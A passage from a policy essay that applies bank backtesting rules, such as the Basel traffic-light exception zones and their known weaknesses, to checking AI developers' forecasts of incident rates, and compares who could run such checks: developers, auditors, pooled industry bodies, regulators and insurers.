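| 5 | Yellow/amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow/amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow/amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow/amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow/amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The worst result raises the multiplier by a third in both versions. The increases are meant to roughly correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses stay within the bank's estimate on only 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank would need to raise its estimate by about 14% to reach 99%, which is close to the multiplier's increase from 3.00 to 3.40.

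Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone faced a penalty unless it could show that its model was sound. Ten or more exceptions normally led to an automatic increase in the bank's capital requirement. The current standard also requires banks to document and explain every exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from its own model to the regulators' standard method.

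Two of the current rules for banks would be especially useful for AI. If a bank can't produce a day's result or risk estimate, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data. Banks must also compare their estimates with actual results and with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed during the day. Regulators use the larger of the two exception counts. An AI developer could similarly publish one A/E for actual use and another that adjusts for changes in the mix of tasks.

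### What the bank test gets wrong

The test often fails to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision calculated that an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing at least five exceptions, while a model whose losses exceed the stated amount twice as often as they should has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The Committee chose three zones because any single cut-off would either reject many accurate models or accept many inaccurate ones.

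The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but one sudden change in financial markets can cause many within a few days. The basic count treats a loss slightly above the estimate the same as an enormous one, although regulators can consider the size when deciding how to respond.

The penalties haven't stopped banks from understating their risks. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its stated risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. Underreporting was especially frequent when risks to the whole financial system were high. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to understate risks when it is short of money or rushing to release a model before a competitor.

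AI regulators may also have less data than bank regulators, because a bank produces a new result every trading day while a developer may have few incidents to count. They could get more data by grading many forecasts together. Suppose a developer states 100 upper limits for different kinds of misbehaviour across several releases, each with 95% confidence. If the forecasts are sound and independent, about five actual rates should exceed their limits, and the chance of ten or more is only 2.8%. If the limits instead fail 10% of the time, a test that flags ten or more failures has a 55% chance of detecting it. Rates for the same model often move together, so the real test would be weaker.

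The capital rules also make overestimation expensive, because a bank that exaggerates its risk must hold more capital. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) argues that regulators should set capital requirements and later penalties together, so that reporting the true risk is the bank's best choice. Applied to AI, this means a high forecast should also bring obligations. A developer that forecasts 10 incidents per million tasks could be required to provide the safeguards for that rate, even if it later reports only two.

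Penalties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. A company that searches its logs carefully may have a higher A/E than one that barely looks. Some American aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement for this reason, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and a safe harbour could offer similar protection for AI incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly. The incidents should still count in the A/E, since leaving them out would make the forecast look better than it was. Regulators should penalise missing records more heavily than poor results that were honestly reported.

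### Who should run the study?

The developer has the data, but it also has an interest in the result. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies under commercial pressure design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for release, not to find as many failures as possible. The same pressure could affect how they count incidents afterwards. These are the main options and the access each would need:

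| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can start immediately | Judges its own forecast | Its own logs, complaints and usage data |
| Outside auditor | Can check raw cases | May depend on the developer for work | Forecasts, exposure records, grader instructions and samples of flagged, rejected and unflagged cases |
| Pooled industry body | Can compare developers and estimate reporting delays | Needs competitors to cooperate | Each member's forecasts, incidents and exposure in a common format |
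| Regulator | Can demand data and impose consequences | May lack staff and technical expertise | Forecast and incident records, with power to inspect the evidence behind them |
| Insurers | Lose money if they misjudge the risk | See mainly insured losses | Claims, policy terms and customers' exposure |

AI researchers have discussed audits and regulatory monitoring in some detail. The roles for a pooled body and for insurers are inferred from how insurers study their own claims.

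An outside auditor can still depend on the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what to examine and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include paying auditors from a common fund, assigning them in rotation from a list kept by the regulator and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings.

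The auditor also needs enough access to find mistakes. If it sees only the incidents the developer has confirmed, it can check the arithmetic but not whether the developer missed or wrongly rejected other cases. The auditor could inspect conversations inside a secure environment without taking copies. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to give auditors meaningful access while protecting companies' secrets and preventing misuse.

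A body that pools developers' records would be most useful for estimating reporting delays and how much developers really differ, since one company's record may be too short. It could work like the American life insurers' joint studies. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than life insurers, so readers might be able to guess which results belong to which developer even if the report omits the names.

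Regulators could build on existing monitoring duties. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that EU rules require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and that the Code of Practice has similar provisions for the most capable general-purpose models. Adding forecasts and exposure data to this monitoring would probably be easier than creating a separate system.

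Insurers would have a strong financial reason to estimate the number of claims accurately, but many AI incidents never lead to a claim. A near miss costs nothing, and a fraud victim may not know AI was involved. Insurers could still publish A/Es for particular kinds of loss, such as business customers' claims for files an agent deleted, if customers tell them how many tasks their agents perform.

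Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. Developers would count incidents and exposure, because nobody else has all the logs. Auditors chosen by the regulator would check samples, and the regulator would hold the original forecasts and publish the results. Developers could begin with everyday misbehaviour, for which they already have forecasts and enough events to count. Meanwhile, a shared body would gather the data on reporting delays needed for rarer incidents.
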